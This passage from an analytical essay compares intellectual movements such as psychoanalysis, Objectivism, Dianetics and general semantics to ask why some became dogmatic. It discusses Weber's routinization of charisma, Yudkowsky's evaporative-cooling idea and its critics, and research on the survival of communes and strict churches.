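| Members live and work only with each other | No | No | No? | No? | No? | No | No? |
| Doctrine claims certainty | No? | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes | No? | No? |
| No outside test can show failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes? |
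| No rival centre of authority | No | Yes? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders are hostile | Yes? | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? |
| **Dogmatic?** | No | Partly | No? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Freud revised his own theories, which suggests modesty, but he also claimed that any properly conducted analysis would support him. Rand's lecturers earned money from her school, but most of her followers had ordinary jobs. Dianetics faced an outside test when Sonya Bianca failed a public demonstration, but after Hubbard turned to past lives, audiences could check much less. Experiments can refute the psychology in the rationalists' Sequences, but there is no agreed test of whether their training works, and a prediction of human extinction is hard to check in time to act on the result.

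Drexler owned his books and many chemists were hostile to him, but nanotechnology did not become dogmatic, so neither condition is sufficient. The lack of an outside test is not sufficient either. Nobody checked whether general semantics seminars made people saner, yet dissenters kept their standing. If the doubtful entries for general semantics are right, it met three of the conditions at once and still stayed open.

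Control of credentials is harder to judge. Psychoanalytic institutes had more of it after 1939 than Freud ever had, and over the following decades they came to tolerate more disagreement. That counts against credential control as a predictor, though some institutes were dogmatic for a long time. It is probably not necessary for dogmatism either, since Objectivism became dogmatic without issuing licences or certificates. The table can't show whether isolation is sufficient, because none of these movements as a whole completely isolated its members.

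Only two factors, certainty and the absence of a rival centre, are present in all three movements that became at least partly dogmatic and missing from the rest. The absence of a rival centre could easily be a result of dogmatism. In Dianetics the order of events suggests it was a cause, because Purcell gave up his rival Foundation in 1954 and Hubbard's association tightened its rules that October. In psychoanalysis it looks more like a result. Zurich was a rival centre until the secret Committee set out to remove Jung, and Adler's new group was another until Freud forbade members to take part in it.

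Outside hostility may also be a result of dogmatism as well as a cause. Wallis thought that a group which claims the only truth will readily come into conflict with the state, because the state requires taxes, schooling and military service regardless of the group's doctrine. Hubbard's association was already revoking certificates in 1954, years before the public conflicts that Wallis analysed with his model.

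### Could the match be luck?

Psychoanalysis before and after Freud's death is one movement, so there are only six cases. Three are dogmatic if we use the column for Freud's lifetime.

If a predictor unrelated to dogmatism is present in three of the six movements, it has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three dogmatic ones exactly by luck, because there are 20 ways to choose three movements from six. With seven independent predictors of this kind, the chance that at least one matches exactly is 1 − (19/20)⁷, or about 30%.

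Here two predictors match. Under the same assumptions, chance would produce two or more matches only about 4% of the time, but those assumptions are too generous. The two predictors are not independent, since leaders who are certain they are right have less reason to tolerate a rival. Whoever fills in such a table also already knows how each movement turned out, and it is easy to read certainty into Rand's essays after learning what happened to Kelley.

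A small change in how the cases are coded would overturn the result. If Freud's changes of mind count against certainty, certainty no longer fits psychoanalysis as a predictor. Someone who favoured control of credentials as the explanation could decide that Freud's movement had that control by the 1920s and that Rand's lecturers depended on her school, and this predictor would then fit every case.

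It is also uncertain which movements count as dogmatic. Psychoanalysis was only partly dogmatic in Freud's lifetime, and if it is classed as open, two of the six movements were dogmatic. A predictor present in two movements would then have a 1 in 15 chance of matching those two by luck, and with seven such predictors, the chance of at least one match would be 38%.

No calculation of this kind can remove the bias towards famous movements. If dozens of forgotten, tolerant circles had founders as certain as Rand, certainty would be a poor predictor of dogmatism, but six well-known cases could not show this.

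A better study would start from a list of movements compiled without regard to how they ended. People who didn't know the outcomes would then code each movement from its early documents. Frickel wanted a record of roughly this kind for scientific movements. It is probably too late to do this for the movements here, since nearly everyone who could code Freud's early papers knows what became of psychoanalysis.

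### What happens to personal authority?

A list of conditions also leaves out how a movement changes over time. The best-known theory of this change comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). He distinguished three grounds for accepting authority: custom, legal rules, and *charisma*, his term for followers' belief that a particular person has exceptional gifts.

Charismatic authority is unstable because it depends on the leader continuing to impress people, and the leader will eventually die. But the followers want the movement to go on because they believe in it, and those who work for it also need secure positions and an income. So they look for ways to make the authority last. The leader can name a successor, the closest followers can choose one, or a relative can inherit. Authority can also attach to an office, so that people obey whoever has gone through the right training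 or ceremony. Weber called this process the *routinization* of charisma.

All the older movements whose founders have died had to transfer the founder's authority in some way. Rand named an heir. Freud tried to make Jung his heir, and when that failed, authority passed to training committees. Kirsner calls qualification by a training analysis "anointment", which fits Weber's idea of an office that people enter through a ceremony. Korzybski's Institute passed to Kendig, and Scientology passed to Miscavige.

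Routinization happened in both open and dogmatic movements, so it doesn't by itself predict how a movement will treat dissent. Some later sociologists did expect it to soften a strict group. According to *Sects and Cults*, H. Richard Niebuhr argued in 1929 that a sect in the strict sense cannot outlast its founding generation. Children are born into the group rather than choosing it, and members grow richer and more comfortable with the surrounding society. Liston Pope's research in the 1940s suggested that much of this change could happen while the founders were still alive.

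J. Milton Yinger and Bryan Wilson then showed that many sects do not follow this path. The Hutterites, who live in their own settlements, stayed apart from wider society long after their founders had died, and so did the Jehovah's Witnesses, even though they live among other people. Secular movements seem to vary in the same way. Psychoanalysts became more tolerant after Freud's death, while the Ayn Rand Institute still insists that Objectivism is a closed system more than forty years after Rand's.

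Whether a movement becomes dogmatic may depend partly on whether authority passes to one person or to several bodies. Peikoff inherited Rand's copyrights and could act alone, whereas Anna Freud and Melanie Klein had to share a training committee in London. This could plausibly explain why the two movements differed in dogmatism, but the comparison covers only two cases, and they differed in many other ways.

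Size might matter too. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites Weber for the idea that a growing organisation writes down its rules and so depends less on the whims of a charismatic leader. Hubbard's policy letters suggest a limit to this, because they made his own method compulsory.

### Evaporative cooling

Weber was mostly concerned with leaders and their staff, but a movement can also become more dogmatic because of who leaves it. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Yudkowsky suggested that a group could become more fanatical after a scandal or a failed prophecy because its doubters left, even if nobody believed any harder than before. The usual explanation for the increased fanaticism was *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own actions. People who have given away their property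 because they thought the world was about to end can hardly bear to admit that they were wrong, so they believe even harder.

The name "evaporative cooling" comes from a way of cooling a gas. Physicists hold atoms in a trap that only the fastest can escape. Each atom that escapes has more energy than average, so the average energy of the rest falls. In a movement, the least committed members leave, which raises the average zeal of those who stay.

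Suppose ten members have zeal scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, with a mean of 5.5. After a scandal, the three least zealous leave. The seven who remain have scores from 4 to 10, so the mean rises to 7, although none of them has changed their mind.

These departures can cause more departures. Suppose that anyone more than two points below the mean feels out of place and leaves. The member with a score of 4 was comfortable when the mean was 5.5, but the mean is now 7. When that member leaves, the mean rises to 7.5, and the member with a score of 5 leaves too. The mean is then 8, and the process stops because the lowest remaining score is 6. Half the group has left, and those who stayed are as zealous as they were at the start.

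Yudkowsky advised groups to delay an expulsion until well after it seems justified, because once the outliers have gone, somebody else becomes the outlier. He saw some use in an articulate troublemaker, whose extreme disagreement makes milder disagreement look normal. But he thought that technical discussions have to exclude people who don't know the subject, and he admitted that his theory of moderation might not have served him well in practice.

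The arithmetic is sound, but the mean moves much only if many people leave from the same end of the scale. In a group of 100 with a mean of 5.5, losing one person with a score of 1 raises the mean only to about 5.55.

Yudkowsky supported the idea with examples but no measurements. The one he knew first-hand was a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. A few social democrats insulted the list's libertarians so harshly that most of them quit, and the list's politics moved well to the left. This fits the mechanism, though the shift was in political opinion and not in zeal.

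His Objectivist example is shakier. He says a large part of the movement left when Rand's affair became known and followed Branden into an "open system" of Objectivism, but this combines two separate splits. Rand's followers did not learn of the affair from her 1968 letter, and it was Kelley who argued for an open system, about twenty years later. Moderates may well have left in 1968, but Rand asked for loyalty in her letter, and the people who stayed could have become more loyal by complying.

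Dianetics fits better, because many of those who objected to Hubbard's changes left for other systems. General semantics lost members for decades without becoming dogmatic, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, since its members seem to have drifted away, and those who drift away are not necessarily the moderates.

Yudkowsky's third example was the group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted in 1954 that a flood would strike on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues joined the group under false pretences. In their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the believers became more convinced after no flood came, and began to seek converts. Yudkowsky pointed out that one member had walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and suspected that the sceptics left first.

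Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, went through newly opened archives and concluded that the book's central claims were false. The group had been recruiting well before the prophesied date, and after it passed, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. One of the researchers had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

Later studies of failed prophecies support the same conclusion. Kelly cites a 1983 study of a Baha'i group that lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after wrongly predicting an apocalypse. If evaporative cooling had occurred, the average conviction of those who stayed should have risen. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions made the group recruit less.

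In another paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that when a group's prophecy fails, the group most often ceases to exist. Scholars had believed otherwise partly because surviving groups are easier to find. Groups that took their prophecy from an accepted source such as the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's own revelations.

This weakens the puzzle Yudkowsky set out to solve, because groups don't seem to come back stronger as often as he thought. It leaves open what happens after a purge or a personal quarrel, when no plain fact, such as a flood that never came, contradicts what members believe.

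A rival explanation for why a group becomes dogmatic is that its members do change their minds. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, discuss *group polarization*, the tendency of people who already lean one way to become more extreme after talking to each other. They suggest that people give too much weight to what others say, especially when everyone has the same sources of information or the group is very unrepresentative. For example, if three members have all read the same essay, a fourth may treat their agreement as three separate pieces of evidence.

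The two processes could easily work together, since the remaining group becomes less representative when moderates leave. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure the same people before and after a split, because polarization would raise individual scores and evaporative cooling alone would leave them unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured Rand's students this way in 1968.

### What larger samples show

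Research on communes has larger samples than comparisons of founders, because communes have an address, a membership and usually a closing date, which makes them easier to count than philosophies. The older studies found that religious communes last much longer than secular ones. One study of 143 American communes from 1776 to 1900 found that 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. According to the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, the anthropologist Richard Sosis found in nineteenth-century records that religious communes lasted an average of 25.3 years and secular ones 6.4 years.

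Bader and colleagues suspected that religious communes lasted longer because of features other than religion. They tried to find out which communes in a 1995 directory still existed in 2000, and could trace 454, of which 85 had disbanded. As in the older studies, religious communes survived more often (86%, against 78% of the others). But religion no longer had a statistically significant effect once they controlled for size, age, leadership, land ownership and several other features.

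Communes that owned their land had about 2.5 times the odds of surviving, and older and larger communes were also more likely to survive.

One study of communes concluded that earlier researchers had almost always been wrong about religion's effect on survival, which goes too far. Because of missing data, the final analysis included only 233 communes. It still estimated almost 50% higher odds of survival for religious communes, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from chance. The researchers had also left out 96 communes they could not trace, many of which had probably folded.

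Still, the study is a reason to be cautious about the table of founders. A pattern that dozens of researchers had accepted became doubtful when someone controlled for other differences, and six movements are too few to control for such differences.

Having a recognised leader made no clear difference to whether a commune survived. Of the communes with a leader, 86% survived, compared with 82% of those without one. But the directory recorded only whether a leader existed, not how that person behaved. It also excluded violent groups and any that stopped members from leaving, so it left out the groups most like an authoritarian sect.

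Economists have approached the subject by studying strict churches. Iannaccone (1992) tried to explain why churches with strange rules and burdensome prohibitions often flourish. Churches attract free riders, who enjoy the singing and the company but contribute little. Only committed members will put up with a rule about dress or diet, so the free riders leave. Those who remain then get more out of the church, because the people around them take part more fully. This is close to a deliberate version of evaporative cooling, in which the leaders make membership more demanding until the least committed members leave.

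Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested a related theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They recorded what each commune required of its members and checked whether the more demanding ones lasted longer. The results partly supported the theory.

The evidence on whether strictness makes churches grow is mixed. Tamney (2005), in *Does Strictness Explain the Appeal of Working-Class Conservative Protestant Congregations?*, reported that the relevant case studies did not support the claim, though most of the congregations studied were middle-class.

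These studies measured whether groups survived, grew or cooperated, not whether they were dogmatic. A group can do all three while its members argue freely. A church that forbids alcohol may allow any amount of debate about scripture, and general semantics, which was fairly open, has survived for almost ninety years. Demanding rules such as dress codes also differ from penalties for dissent such as expulsion, because they apply to every member rather than only to those who disagree.

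Iannaccone meant his model to cover secular groups such as political parties and communes too, but later research gives little support for that. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) reports that earlier studies had repeatedly linked demanding requirements to cooperation in religious groups but not in secular ones. It compared 11 secular groups, including four American college fraternities that demand a great deal of their members, and again found no evident link between such demands and trust. One suggested reason is that secular groups lack repeated rituals tied to supernatural beliefs. If so, Scientology is the only movement in the table to which the findings on strict churches are likely to apply.
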